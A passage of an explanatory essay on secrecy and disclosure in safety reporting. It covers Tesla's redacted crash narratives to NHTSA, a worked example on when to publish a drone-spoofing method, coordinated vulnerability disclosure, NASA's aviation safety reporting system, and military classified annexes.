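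The order requires Tesla to give NHTSA the complete version, although TechRadar suggests that the redactions also keep this information from the authorities. NHTSA can therefore investigate, but researchers, other carmakers and the victims' families can't check its conclusions. European readers have a similar problem because the Dutch file on Tesla's system is also sealed (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). NHTSA is separately investigating whether Tesla reports crashes properly. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November that the matching work had identified three more deaths.

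Tesla argued in a 2025 court case that competitors could use the hidden data to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performs. Companies also worry about lawsuits, and a narrative can identify an injured person. These concerns are legitimate, but they don't justify blacking out nearly every narrative in full. NHTSA instructs companies to mark only the passages that need protection. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that the order still allows companies to hide critical details. The other carmakers' openness suggests that a company can publish narratives and stay competitive. Tesla may have more to lose, though, because it accounts for about 85% of the reports on partly automated cars, a share that partly reflects how much its customers use the software.

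### Publishing how an attack worked

Secrecy is easier to justify when a finding explains how somebody fooled a machine. Suppose spoofers cause one crash a month among all drones with the delivery company's receiver, publishing the method would raise that to five, and operators need two months to install a fix.

- If the company publishes everything at once, there will be 5 × 2 = 10 more crashes.
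- If it privately warns every operator and publishes after three months, there will be 1 × 2 = 2.
- If a fifth of the drones belong to operators who never get the private warning, there will be 2 in the first two months, 0.2 in the third, and 5 × 0.2 × 2 = 2 after publication, or 4.2 in total.
- If it tells nobody, one crash a month continues indefinitely, and the total passes 10 after ten months.

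The private warning works best here only if it stays private. A leak on the first day would lead to the same 10 crashes as immediate publication. The calculation also depends on publication eventually reaching everyone, so the company should set a publication date.

Software security researchers follow a similar arrangement called coordinated disclosure. They report a weakness to the manufacturer and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days. Google's Project Zero team reported that manufacturers fixed 93% of the weaknesses it sent them between 2019 and 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Independent evidence also suggests that the threat of publication speeds up repairs. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that once a weakness was public, a manufacturer was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

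Ninety days may be too short to fix a drone or car that needs a new antenna. In that case, the researcher could first publish a temporary precaution, such as avoiding a certain route, and hold back the details of the attack. Coordinated disclosure also works poorly when the manufacturer can't reach the owners, as with modified versions of comma.ai's software.

### Confidential reports and classified annexes

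Aviation protects the person who reports a weakness but does not keep the weakness secret. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The accident helped lead to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within 10 days, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people trust the system. It is harder to show how many accidents the reports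 have prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. The reports also can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

A similar system for driverless cars and AI agents would need to protect employees from their employers as well as from regulators. For example, an engineer at Cruise who wanted to mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian might have feared losing their job more than losing a licence.

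Military investigators often divide their findings between two documents. After a serious accident, the US Air Force can hold a safety investigation, whose witness statements stay confidential, and a separate investigation whose report it can release. This is how the public learned that the controller of the Global Hawk lost over Afghanistan had followed the correct procedures. Investigators can also put technical details in a classified annex. The public part might state that a false signal diverted a drone and that the software had no cross-check, while the annex gives the signal's strength and timing.

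Little public evidence shows how well classified annexes work, because outsiders can't see whether the right people read or acted on them. Officials can also use annexes to hide embarrassing findings as easily as military secrets. An independent reviewer with clearance could check that each deletion protects something an enemy could use. The public part should at least give the type of cause, the investigators' confidence in it and the action taken. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry into the Minab school strike, and so far it has officially made none of this information public.
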